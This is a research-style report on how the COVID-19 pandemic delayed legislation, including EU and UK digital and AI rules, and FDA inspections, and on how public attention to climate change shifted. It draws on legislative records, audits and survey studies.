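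Their figures also show that a share can mislead when the total is small. Health's share of question time peaked in the first half of 2018, two years before the pandemic, when an election had cut the total to 21 questions, six of them about health. For written questions, a program assigned the topics and was right in 71.6% of the 800 cases that researchers checked by hand. Errors at that rate are unlikely to create a doubling, but they could easily hide a small fall in a minor subject such as technology.

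### The US Congress and Hungary

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members of the U.S. Congress say on the floor. The count covers every quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. Mentions rose much more with COVID-19 cases than with SARS or swine flu cases. Because the study counted only talk about diseases, it cannot show what members stopped discussing.

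Their account of the calendar is more useful. Between March and June 2020, Congress held three series of votes, all on COVID-19 legislation, and put off other legislative business until late in the year. Distancing also slowed the work, because members of the House of Representatives voted in small groups and votes that normally took 5 or 15 minutes took hours. Extra staff would not have sped up those votes, so the delay reflects a loss of physical access as well as of attention.

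Congress seems to have passed much of the delayed legislation later. Pew Research Center counted 344 laws from the Congress of 2019 and 2020, of which 151, or 44%, passed in its last two months. That was the highest share for a closing period since at least 1973–74. Roll Call's *Congress saw more bills introduced in 2019* (2020) reports that Congress enacted 105 laws in 2019. This leaves about 88 for the first ten months of 2020, or nearly nine a month, almost the same rate as in 2019. At least 11 of the 88 were COVID-19 laws, so Congress passed other laws slightly more slowly than in 2019 until the last two months.

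Congress's two-year deadline explains the rush better than a return of attention does, so the rush doesn't contradict the German finding about rebounds. Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends must start again in the next one, so sponsors have a strong reason to finish what they can, often by adding their measures to a must-pass spending bill. The totals also don't separate major reforms from minor ones or show which bills died.

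Some members tried to keep an issue alive by linking it to the pandemic. *In coronavirus-gripped Washington, rhetoric rises but anti-China bills stall* (Churchill) reported that about 300 bills and resolutions challenging Beijing had stalled, while many lawmakers promoted resolutions condemning China's handling of the outbreak. A count of proposals about China would have included those resolutions even though the earlier bills made no progress.

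Hungary's experience suggests that the legal form of a pandemic response affects how much other lawmaking it displaces. A 2020 law let the government rule by decree on pandemic matters. In preliminary results, Pokornyi's *Changes and constancy in Hungarian parliamentary work* found that the prime minister's speeches to parliament turned to the virus, while the laws it passed stayed focused on other fields. Germany's health orders similarly kept some crisis work out of parliament. Decrees can leave a legislature time for other bills, but the ministries that write them often also prepare ordinary bills, and none of these counts include the hours those ministries lose.

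## Laws delayed by the pandemic, including rules for digital technology and AI

The German, Italian and Hungarian parliaments kept meeting, so researchers could count what they worked on. Lex-Atlas' *Parliaments during the pandemic* compared 39 countries and found that 23 parliaments (59%) stayed open, while the other 16 closed or suspended their work. Closures seem at first to be the clearest case of a crisis pushing out other business, because a closed parliament can't debate anything.

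### Legislatures that stopped

*COVID-19 and Legislative Activity* (Waismel-Manor, Bar-Siman-Tov and colleagues, 2020) covered 159 countries and found no relation between the severity of COVID-19 in a country and how far that country limited its legislature. If overload had caused the closures, they should have been most common where the outbreak was worst. Political factors predicted the limits better. Healthy democracies mostly kept their legislatures running, frail ones were more likely to restrict them, and in partly free countries the use of technology reduced the risk of restriction. The version published in 2022, *Should I Stay (Open) or Should I Close?*, adds that features of the governing coalition could also lead to closure. Both versions warn that leaders may use a health risk as an excuse to silence the legislature.

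This counts against the simple explanation that a bigger emergency leaves less time for everything else. A government that suspends parliament when it has few cases has made a political choice, so a bill that stalled there is weak evidence that officials were too busy to deal with it.

The result rules out severity as a general explanation for closures, but it doesn't show that open parliaments kept up with their other work. The study measured whether legislatures could operate, so a parliament that met every day and discussed only the virus would look unaffected. Severity is also a loose measure of how busy a government was, because a country that locked down after a hundred cases may have had as much to organise as one with ten thousand.

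The pandemic halted work at the New York state Capitol in 2020 just as serious budget talks were about to begin, and lawmakers returned in late spring for a shortened session. The two chambers agreed on 413 bills in 2020 and 892 in the first half of 2021, according to a count by the New York Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation (Bay News 9, 2021). Some of the 2021 bills may have been left over from 2020, so the gap may overstate the permanent loss. The number rose while the pandemic continued, after meetings had moved partly to video, which suggests that the closed building reduced lawmaking in 2020 more than a lack of attention did.

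Anderson, Albright and colleagues, in *Learning from Crisis*, studied how state legislatures responded to the pandemic itself. They searched a national database for bills from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID and found 1,191 on health, 597 on budgets and 164 on housing and welfare. The health bills included 373 on public health, and states adopted 68 of these (18%). About 46% of bills with sponsors from both parties passed, compared with 12% of those sponsored only by Democrats and 14% of those sponsored only by Republicans.

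The number of public health bills in a state had no clear link to its case counts or hospital admissions. Among the most active states, the number rose with Joe Biden's share of the 2020 presidential vote. Anderson and colleagues suspect that many bills were political statements that their sponsors did not expect to pass. If so, legislators spent some of their time on COVID-19 by choice, not because the disease forced them to. The study did not count bills on other subjects, so it can't show which ones were crowded out.

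### How the European Commission chose what to delay

The European Commission left a clearer record of what it delayed, because its yearly work programme gives the quarter in which it plans to adopt each proposal. When it revised the 2020 programme on 27 May, after a spring of unplanned crisis measures, it printed the old dates beside the new ones.

The European Commission had begun choosing which initiatives to delay in April. In an internal draft, the Commission (2020) gave reasons for each item. For example, a proposal on informing consumers about green products could wait until 2021 "without undue detriment". According to the draft, as quoted in Aclima's *Full list of delayed European Green Deal initiatives* (2020), staff were under unprecedented pressure from COVID-19 files, and less essential work was to be delayed "to free up capacity". Agence Europe's *European Commission delays many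 initiatives because of COVID-19* (2020) reported that the draft treated a common phone charger as non-essential. The draft also moved the Digital Services Act, a planned law on the responsibilities of online platforms, into 2021.

By 27 May the European Commission had restored the Digital Services Act's original date. It listed the act among the initiatives that were essential to, or supportive of, the immediate recovery, alongside building renovation and help for young people seeking work. The revised annex shows how the Commission treated eight digital proposals that needed legislation.

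| Proposal | Date planned in January 2020 | Date planned in May 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act | Q4 2020 | Q4 2020 |
| New competition tool | Q4 2020 | Q4 2020 |
| Review of cybersecurity rules | Q4 2020 | Q4 2020 |
| Crypto-assets | Q3 2020 | Q3 2020 |
| Cyber resilience of financial firms | Q3 2020 | Q3 2020 |
| Follow-up to the AI White Paper | Q4 2020 | Q1 2021 |
| Mobile roaming | Q4 2020 | Q1 2021 |
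| Common phone chargers | Q3 2020 | Q1 2021 |

Across all subjects, nine initiatives moved from 2020 into 2021, and none with a stated quarter moved by more than two quarters. Cooley's *EU Adjusted 2020 Work Programme* (2020) noted a similar delay, of six months, to the revision of the EU's general product safety rules. The revision was meant to address risks from new technologies, among other things.

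One planned law did give way to a crisis measure. The European Commission had planned to propose in late 2020 a permanent scheme to support national unemployment insurance. It marked the plan "temporary instrument adopted" because it had already created an emergency loan programme called SURE. It did not propose the permanent scheme during that term.

The April draft is better evidence of crowding out than the May announcement because officials were writing privately about capacity and had little reason to exaggerate the problem to one another. In public, the Commission attributed the "slight delays" mostly to the need to learn from the crisis and consult properly. Both explanations can be true, since consultation during lockdown is slower and also takes staff time. The Commission allowed up to six extra weeks of consultation, where possible, for initiatives due soon. It would not open consultations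 on postponed initiatives without a special reason, so these could lose preparation time as well as their place in the calendar.

### From the AI White Paper to the AI Act

The EU's AI rules were late before the pandemic began. According to Clifford Chance's *New legislation for AI in Europe* (2020), the new Commission had promised legislative proposals on AI within 100 days of taking office on 1 December 2019, which meant by early March 2020. In January, the Commission's work programme scheduled the legislation for the last quarter of the year, and on 19 February the Commission instead published a White Paper setting out policy options for comment.

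The White Paper recommended a risk-based approach, with extra obligations for the most hazardous uses of AI. Developers of those systems might have to pass an assessment before selling them, possibly including tests, inspections, and audits of the algorithms and training data. The Commission needed comments on these ideas from industry and the public, but lockdown slowed the consultation, which was extended by 26 days from its original deadline of 19 May. Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline first to 31 May and then to 14 June, to give people more time to reply.

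According to FinTech Futures' *Coronavirus crisis forces the EU to redraw its digital strategy*, EU officials told the Financial Times that the outbreak had exposed limits in the Commission's data strategy. The strategy had suggested training European algorithms on European data, but the outbreak showed officials how much depended on getting high-quality data at all.

On 26 May, a day before the revised programme appeared, the Dutch authorities published a paper opposing the postponement of the AI legislation, according to Agence Europe (2020). The Commission still delayed it by one quarter. The annex gives no separate reason for the AI delay, so the stated cause is the general one, the pandemic and the need to consult. Nothing in the record links the delay to a particular team of officials who had moved to other work.

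The Commission then missed the new date too. In September 2020, a senior official still expected the proposal by the first quarter of 2021 "at the latest" (Kroet, 2020, *EU tech companies to see commission's AI legal proposals by Q1 2021*). But in March 2021, officials were still drafting it and planned to publish in April, according to a presentation by Scalzo (2021).

Quality control explains this last delay better than COVID-19 does. Major proposals need a study of their likely effects, called an impact assessment, which the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board must approve. If the board gives a negative opinion, officials must revise and resubmit the study. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum to the AI proposal, the board rejected the first version after a meeting in December 2020. Its later opinion is dated 22 March 2021, nine days before the quarter ended.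 The Commission presented the proposal on 21 April 2021, as stated in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) by the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS.

The proposal came more than 13 months after the 100-day deadline. Nearly ten months of that delay were already in the January 2020 timetable. The pandemic could explain at most the remaining three and a half months or so after the end of 2020, and the December rejection probably explains some of those. The final law entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the proposal, so even a three-month delay was a small part of the time it took to regulate AI in Europe.

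Rules on liability for harm caused by AI fared worse. The annex included them in the same legislative follow-up, but the Commission did not propose them until September 2022, and it announced in 2025 that it would withdraw them. Disagreement over whether the rules were needed had more to do with that outcome than COVID-19 did. Still, one late entry in a work programme can cover several laws with very different outcomes.

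### Britain's Online Harms Bill

Ministers blamed the pandemic more clearly for delaying Britain's plan to regulate online platforms than for delaying any other digital law. The government first put forward the idea in 2017. Pressure grew after the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had taken her own life after viewing harmful material online, spoke publicly about her death. In April 2019 the government published a White Paper proposing a duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to protect users from harm. In February 2020 it suggested that Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, should enforce the duty, and it promised a full response to the consultation "in the spring".

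That response didn't come in the spring. When a member of parliament asked why, Caroline Dinenage, the minister for digital and culture, replied on 15 May that her department, like the rest of government, was giving priority to COVID-19 (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2020). She had given a fuller account to a House of Lords committee three days earlier. The transcript, in UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies*, shows that she had hoped to publish the response over the summer and now expected to do so by the end of the year. She attributed the delay to the pandemic's effect on her department, other interruptions to parliamentary business over the previous six months (which had included a general election), and new lessons from the crisis that officials wanted to include.

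Critics said the delays began before the pandemic. Baroness Kidron, a member of the committee, told Dinenage that several secretaries of state and several Queen's Speeches, which set out the government's plans for laws, had promised more or less the same thing. Carnegie UK's *Home Affairs Select Committee Call for Evidence on Online Harms* (2020) called the delay unsurprising given "rolling policy crises and a changing cast of Ministers". On this account, COVID-19 further interrupted a project that already lacked consistent ministerial backing.

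The Age Appropriate Design Code, a smaller measure that sets privacy standards for online services children use, shows the delay in Parliament more clearly because there was nothing left to negotiate. It had cleared its last European check by late April 2020 and only needed to go before Parliament. Dinenage told the committee in May that there was a backlog and she was waiting for a slot. The government laid the code before Parliament that summer, according to the BBC's *Online Harms bill* (2020). The finished code therefore waited weeks or a couple of months, even at the height of the disruption.

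The bill itself took much longer. Computer Weekly's *Government evades being pinned to a date for online harms legislation* reported that in 2020 the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, assured MPs that legislation would arrive within the current session. The full response came out in December 2020, but the session ended the following April without a bill. A draft appeared in May 2021, and a committee of both Houses examined it for much of the rest of that year. Lord Puttnam, who chaired the Lords committee, had urged this extra step on Dinenage in the same meeting in May 2020, a few weeks before he told the BBC that the government had "managed to lose" the bill. Extra scrutiny can improve a law, and the months it added here were a deliberate choice.

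The government introduced the bill in March 2022. In July it postponed the remaining House of Commons debates while the Conservative Party chose a new leader to replace Boris Johnson. The bill did not return until December, after two changes of prime minister. It became law as the Online Safety Act in October 2023, four and a half years after the White Paper.

A fair guess seems to be that the pandemic explains roughly a sixth to a third of the delay, depending on how fast the law would otherwise have moved. If the government had responded in spring 2020, introduced a bill that autumn and passed it within a year, the act would have arrived about 24 months earlier than it did. The response came about six and a half months after the end of spring, or three and a half months after the end of summer, the date Dinenage said she had hoped for. Even if COVID-19 caused all of that slip, it accounts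 for only 15% to 27% of the 24 months. On a slower timetable, with the law passing in spring 2022, the range is 19% to 36%. The true share might be higher, because the estimate leaves out any time that officials lost to the pandemic in 2021, but the estimate also attributes some effects of the 2019 election to COVID-19, and correcting for that would lower the share.

The delay mattered more than its length suggests because the technology kept changing. Baroness Morris of Yardley told ministers that when the government got to the legislation, it would be solving a problem from two years earlier. A similar delay to a bridge safety law would leave people exposed for longer, but the bridges would be much the same, whereas a delayed law on social media or AI may need partial redrafting.

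### Postponing a finished law

The EU adopted new medical device rules in 2017 to strengthen the checks on products from surgical masks to pacemakers, and most of the requirements were due to apply from 26 May 2020. On 3 April, the European Commission proposed delaying them by a year. According to its *Commission postpones application of the Medical Devices Regulation* (2020), it did so because of the risk of shortages if authorities and certification bodies, whose capacity was limited, had to switch to the new system in the middle of the crisis. The older rules would stay in force in the meantime.

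The European Parliament and the Council agreed within three weeks, and the change took effect on 24 April. The EU justified it by saying that governments, hospitals and companies would very likely be unable to apply the new rules properly on time (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2020/561*, 2020). So officials relaxed the rules deliberately, but they did so because they expected a shortage of staff. Lawmakers also kept the delay narrow, leaving a separate regulation on diagnostic tests on its original date in May 2022.

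It is less clear that the extra year solved the problem. Notified bodies, the organisations that governments appoint to certify devices, still had to audit manufacturers during lockdown, partly remotely. *Moved Date of Application* (2020), by the law firm Sidley, predicted that the postponement would create little if any extra capacity for them. It also noted that the EU had kept the May 2025 deadline for selling off devices approved under the old rules, which shortened the transition by a year. Sidley's doubts about capacity look sound in hindsight. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028 because notified bodies still could not certify them all in time, a shortage that the pandemic had worsened but not caused.

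This case also shows that the EU could legislate quickly in April 2020, while its officials were listing proposals to postpone. Little attention was available for subjects outside the crisis, but a short text with one purpose and no opponents did not need much.

### Federal AI policy in the United States

Congress passed its main AI law of the period, the National AI Initiative Act, during the pandemic. House members introduced it in March 2020, and Congress attached it to the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act created a committee of outside advisers and a White House office to coordinate AI research across agencies. It had few opponents because it gave no regulator new powers over companies, and it didn't need separate floor time because it was part of a bill that Congress passes every year. Its passage is therefore weak evidence of how a law restricting AI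 developers would have fared.

Agencies were slower to carry out the policies they already had. In December 2022, Stanford researchers reported that they could publicly verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements in two executive orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and a 2020 law on the government's own use of AI. These requirements look like the kind of work a pandemic would push aside, since they were for plans and inventories that few people outside government would miss.

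Some of the delay came before the pandemic, however. The 2019 order gave the White House budget office 180 days, until August 2019, to tell agencies how to approach the regulation of AI. The office released a draft in January 2020, about five months late and before COVID-19 became a crisis in the United States. It issued the final guidance that November, so the pandemic can explain at most the ten months between the two.

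President Biden issued a broader order in 2023, after the emergency. *Tracking US AI Executive Order*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found 16% of the requirements it tracked in progress and no conclusive evidence that another 13% were complete, which leaves about 71% complete. Agencies may have done better because they had more time after the pandemic, but the 2023 order also had tight deadlines and the White House's attention. Both assessments depend on what agencies publish, and only a few give clear updates, so agencies may have done more than the researchers could confirm.

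### How long the delays lasted, and which laws escaped them

The pandemic can plausibly explain only short delays to the digital laws, at most about four months for the EU's AI proposal and seven for the British response on online harms. The longest postponement that lawmakers openly attributed to COVID-19 was one year, for the medical device regulation. The much longer delays had other causes, such as elections, changes of leader, rejected impact assessments and three years of negotiation over the AI Act. Attributing the whole gap between these laws' promised and actual dates to the pandemic would overstate the delay it caused several times over.

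Most of the proposals were delayed rather than abandoned, partly because of institutional rules. A Commission proposal that misses its planned quarter stays in the plan until someone removes it, whereas an American bill dies when its Congress ends. But the postponed items that the Commission had rated least urgent were delayed again. It proposed the common charger rules in September 2021 and the green consumer rules in March 2022, about six and nine months after their respective revised dates. This fits Knill and Steinebach's no-rebound prediction. The Commission met its revised date for the roaming proposal, which had a deadline because the existing rules were due to expire in 2022.

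Digital policy had some protection because lockdown moved work, school and shopping online. The Commission argued that recovery required faster "green and digital transitions", and Dinenage told the Lords that the pandemic had underlined the dangers people face on the internet. Online platforms had become what Knill and Steinebach call crisis-proximate. But that can't by itself explain the return of the Digital Services Act, because Europe was already under lockdown when the April draft postponed it. Someone inside or outside the Commission must have argued successfully for bringing it back. The Dutch government tried to do the same for AI and failed.

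A close connection to the crisis can also lead governments to delay a rule. The EU postponed its medical device regulation because hospitals needed masks and ventilators quickly and stricter checks might have held them up. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, would have restrained platforms without interrupting the supply of anything the emergency required. Whether AI rules would be more like the device rules or the Digital Services Act depends on how governments were using AI at the time. If hospitals and laboratories came to rely on AI systems during a pandemic, officials would face the same pressure to set aside requirements to test those systems before use.

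## Surveys and media data on public attention

Ministers can postpone a law more easily when the public has stopped asking for it, so a crisis that makes people forget other problems could weaken oversight even where officials still have time for it. Climate change is a good test case because school strikes had made it prominent in 2019 and researchers tracked both its salience (how much people talk about it) and public concern (how serious people say it is when asked). In 2020 its salience fell sharply, while most surveys found that concern barely changed.

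### How much people talked about climate change

*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed every link that Facebook users in the United States shared or reshared from August 2019 to December 2020. It counted a link as about climate if the link's title or summary contained "climate change" or "global warming" in any of 21 languages. Up to 23 March 2020, the median daily share of such links was 0.25%. From 24 March to 8 August it was 0.05%, a fall of 80%. The fall was between 77% and 83% in all four regions of the country.

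Spisak and colleagues found that the number of climate links fell in much the same way as their share. The share alone could have fallen simply because the total number of posts grew, as with the Bundestag's bills. *Experts and authorities receive disproportionate attention on Twitter during the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) does report a considerable rise in tweets from every category of account it covered.

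Rauchfleisch, Siegen and Vogler (2021), in *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change*, estimated how much the pandemic reduced attention to climate change in Switzerland. They collected about a million articles from 34 news outlets, and the tweets of nearly 300,000 Swiss users, from April 2019 to October 2020. To estimate climate coverage without the pandemic, they fitted a statistical model to coverage up to the end of January 2020 and projected it forward. After January, news outlets published 46% fewer climate articles than projected, or about 60 fewer a day, and users posted 55% fewer climate tweets. Activists tried to link climate change to the pandemic with hashtags such as #fighteverycrisis, but few other people did. In 2020, 11% of climate tweets mentioned COVID-19, while only 0.5% of COVID-19 tweets mentioned climate.

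Both studies probably overstate the pandemic's effect because their baselines come from an unusually busy period for climate news, which included the strikes of September 2019 and the Australian bushfires. The Swiss model adjusted for the day of the week but not for one-off peaks like these. Television coverage followed a similar path, with very little airtime for climate change at the end of 2017, close to the most in a decade at the end of 2019, and much less from March 2020, according to The GDELT Project's *The Climate Crisis Is Displaced By Covid-19 Coverage*. Coverage would probably have declined somewhat without the pandemic, but it is unlikely to have fallen so abruptly in the month of the first lockdowns.

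Sharing of climate content on Facebook rebounded in the autumn of 2020, during record wildfires and droughts, then fell back to a low level. The increase was largest in the western US states, where many of the fires were. This resembles the pattern in German lawmaking, where neglected policy fields mostly regained attention when a shock hit the field itself.

Studies agree that the number of climate tweets fell below its 2019 level during the pandemic, but disagree about how long the drop lasted. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found fewer climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. Their yearly totals, as reported in TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*, fell from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. Repke, Callaghan and colleagues (2024),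 in *How global crises compete for our attention*, analysed 13.5 million tweets and found a strong recovery in 2021, towards the pre-pandemic level. Peach, in *Climate Attention on Twitter*, counted an average of 1,237 climate tweets a day in 2021, still 13% below 2019, although the three busiest days she recorded were also in 2021. The three collections differ in size and presumably in search terms, which may explain the disagreement.

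Repke and colleagues also found that attention to activist movements did not recover with the rest of the climate debate. People talked more about causes and solutions, and less about the school strikes. This shift may affect officials more than the drop in total tweets, because movements make specific demands and keep repeating them.

### How worried people were

In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. She originally used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The hypothesis predicts that frightened people will come to see other dangers as less serious, not just that they will talk about them less.

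Climate Policy's *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (2020) describes an analysis of survey answers from more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. Concern about climate change tended to fall during economic distress, and a rise in unemployment could reduce it sharply in the short term.

COVID-19 was a harder test of the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, and the results mostly went against it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Average answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by just 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents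 also became slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Survey respondents rated climate change about as highly as before, but it made up a much smaller share of tweets from Britain. Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million tweets with a UK location. The share containing the word "climate" fell 56%, from 0.145% between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

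Other events between the two surveys, such as the 2019 protests and Britain's new legal commitment to net-zero emissions by 2050, could have raised concern about climate change and hidden a loss due to the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely, because very few respondents had taken part in the protests and those who had heard of such events were no more likely to have changed their views. Dropout could also have hidden a loss, since only 67% of the people surveyed in 2019 answered again and those who cared less about climate change may have been more likely to drop out.

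Studies elsewhere in Europe found small changes in both directions. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* followed 634 parents of children at Dutch-language schools in Belgium from September 2019 to the summer of 2020. Their score on a 0-to-1 index of environmental attitudes went from 0.737 to 0.731, a difference small enough to be chance. They also reported sorting and reducing their waste slightly more, perhaps because they were at home. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, studied a panel of 7,998 Norwegians between January 2020 and January 2021. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, describe the Norwegian result as a small decrease, cite another study that found concern rising in several European countries, and call the evidence on the finite-pool hypothesis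 mixed. In the Netherlands, three-quarters of adults were concerned about how climate change would affect future generations, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Three-quarters of Dutch concerned about impact of climate change*. The survey ran from February to June 2020, so it shows that concern was high during the first wave but not whether it had fallen.

### Why the results seem to clash

Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, seems to contradict Evensen and colleagues. He compared the same people's answers in November 2019 and June 2020, using a large British panel, and concluded that the pandemic had caused people to give climate change and the environment lower priority. The proportion who named either as the country's most important issue fell by about one percentage point. On a scale from 0 (full priority to the economy) to 10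 (full priority to the environment), the average answer moved about a quarter of a point towards the economy.

People can name only one most important issue in response to these questions, so anyone who switches to the pandemic has to drop something else. Evensen and colleagues let people rate climate change by itself, so a person could call it very serious without ranking it against other threats. Beiser-McGrath's study therefore mostly shows a change in priorities, despite its title. His starting point may also have been higher than the one in April, because by November 2019 Britain had been through months of climate protests and was in the middle of an election campaign.

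Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used surveys, Twitter data and news data to test both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They suggested that people may have a finite pool of attention, and reported only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber co-wrote the paper, which makes its conclusion more persuasive because she had reason to defend the original idea.

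The best recent evidence on the other side is *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19 (2025)*, which applied three word-counting tools to nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022. Tweets expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after adjustments for climate news, disasters and the 2020 US election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. But the people who tweet about climate change vary from month to month. If the most alarmed activists tweeted less, as the decline in tweets about the school strikes suggests, the average tweet would become calmer without anybody worrying less. A panel that follows the same people avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight as a measure of worry.

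Worry may also not be a fixed quantity that people divide up. Ogunbode, Player and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, cite a survey of 539 young British adults in which those who worried more often about climate change also worried more often about the economy, politics and COVID-19. Some people are more anxious than others, so this doesn't rule out a limit on how much each person can worry. In Błaszczyk and Dyczek's survey of Ukraine in autumn 2023, about 52% of respondents said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% were worried about suffering from climate-related weather within three years. There is no figure from before the invasion to compare this with, but many people clearly still worried about it despite a large immediate threat.

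Money worries probably crowd out environmental concern more than fear of disease does. Among the Belgian parents, those who wanted to postpone green measures to save the economy became less environmentally minded, while those who opposed postponement became more so. Parents who put health first also became less environmentally minded, but their change did not differ reliably from other parents'. In Britain, the move towards the economy was marked among people who had become worried about their living costs. The Belgian survey asked about these priorities only in the second round, so parents who had already become less environmentally minded may have been readier to postpone green measures. Still, the results agree with the older evidence on unemployment. A pandemic with a long recession and little income support might have reduced environmental concern much more than COVID-19 did.

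### What matters to regulators

Salience is more useful than concern for predicting what happens to a regulation during a crisis. Lawmakers respond to what is in the news, as Italian members of parliament did in their questions about health. A citizen who still thinks climate change is serious, but has stopped mentioning it, puts no pressure on a minister to keep a bill on schedule. Concern matters more after the crisis, because campaigners can revive interest more easily if they don't have to persuade people that the problem exists.

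In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 3,203 Americans in April 2020 to a survey about either the coronavirus or climate change. A quarter of them ended the survey by choosing the policies they supported from a list that covered both topics. Those surveyed about the virus were more likely to support policies against it, and those surveyed about climate change were more likely to support climate policies. People who backed strong action on one threat also tended to back it on the other, so the two causes did not inherently compete for support.

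Opponents of regulation can also benefit from staying silent. Kammerer (2025) studied the climate debate in German and Swiss media in 2020 and found that mainly pro-environment groups linked climate change to COVID-19. Business-minded groups left the subject alone, which may have reduced pressure for stricter climate policy. AI developers who want weaker rules could do the same in a pandemic, without having to argue publicly against testing or inspection.

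These data are indirect evidence about governments. A fall in Facebook links doesn't show that any official stopped working on emissions rules, and strong public interest doesn't guarantee action. The Belgian study notes that gun control, immigration and climate change have regularly drawn attention in the United States with little or no policy response. *Climate Policy Elites' Twitter Interactions across Nine Countries (2024)* comes closest to policymakers, because it covers organisations involved in climate policy rather than the general public. Their climate activity on Twitter also dipped during the pandemic, then peaked again around the UN climate conference of November 2021. But an organisation can tweet less about a subject while its specialists keep working on it.

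Survey and media data on public attention are more relevant to new laws than to routine inspections. Few people knew before 2020 how often councils inspected restaurants, so a loss of public interest is unlikely to explain why the visits stopped.

### The rise and fall of attention to COVID-19

Attention to the pandemic rose within weeks. *Experts and authorities receive disproportionate attention on Twitter during the COVID-19 crisis* measured how often COVID-19 keywords appeared in tweets from different categories of account. In early January 2020, they appeared in no more than 2.5% of tweets from any category. Between mid-March and early April, the share peaked at 21% for government and politics accounts and 11% even for sports accounts. In Switzerland, coronavirus stories at times made up as much as 70% of news coverage. *Evolving concerns* sorted 41,569 worries that a group of British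 adults described over two years, and about two-thirds were about harm to the respondents or to other people.

Public attention to COVID-19 took about two years to fade. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem. By the middle of 2022 only a few per cent did, well before WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. The figure had risen again during new waves of infection, and vaccines had made the disease less deadly, so people were partly responding to a smaller danger rather than losing interest. The decline fits Downs's issue-attention cycle in one respect, because attention faded before the problem was solved. COVID-19 still contributed to more than 200,000 deaths in the United States in 2022.

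Preparedness for the next pandemic fits the cycle more closely. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on it over seven to ten years, and in 2022 it asked Congress for more than $80 billion over five. Congress approved neither plan but gave existing programmes modest increases. It then let parts of the main US preparedness law lapse in September 2023. Fading attention was only part of the reason, since the parties also disagreed about how to pay for the response and how well the health agencies had handled it. But the parties had disagreed in 2020 too, and Congress still approved trillions of dollars for the emergency.

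International work continued more slowly and without much public interest. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement by May 2024. They adopted one a year late, in May 2025, after the United States had announced in January that it would leave WHO. They left the hardest question, the rules on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines that companies make from them, for a later annex. Diplomats with a mandate and a deadline could evidently keep working after the public had lost interest.

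In December 2022, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, the kind of institution that Downs expected to outlast public interest. The office still existed in law in 2025, but the next administration had reportedly left it with almost no staff. An AI testing body set up during a burst of public alarm could likewise keep its legal powers but lose the staff to use them.

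## Audits of inspection backlogs and reassigned staff

Auditors can study why inspections stopped in 2020 more directly than opinion researchers can, because they can count visits in an agency's own database and interview its inspectors. But auditors still depend largely on officials for explanations, and officials may prefer to blame the pandemic or a staff shortage rather than their own choices.

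### The FDA's drug inspections

GAO counted the FDA's drug plant inspections by fiscal year, which runs from October to September, so fiscal 2020 includes more than five normal months.

| Fiscal year | Foreign | Domestic | Total | Total compared with 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 | 100% |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 | 45% |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 | 22% |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 | 46% |
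| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 | 64% |

The table reflects both a pause in inspections and a slow recovery. The pause lasted until July 2021 in the United States and March 2022 abroad, or longer in China. The FDA had planned to resume scheduling routine foreign inspections in February 2022 but postponed them because of the Omicron variant, according to ECA Academy's *US Gov. Office asks FDA to improve Foreign Inspection Program* (2022).

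At its 2019 rate, the FDA would have made about 6,700 inspections over the next four years. It made 2,943, so it missed roughly 3,740, or more than two years' work. About 60% of the shortfall came in fiscal 2020 and 2021, 24% in fiscal 2022, when foreign inspections were still on hold for the first five months, and 16% in fiscal 2023, when the agency could inspect almost everywhere. The slow recovery therefore accounts for between a sixth and two-fifths of the missed inspections, depending on how much of the 2022 shortfall is attributed to it.

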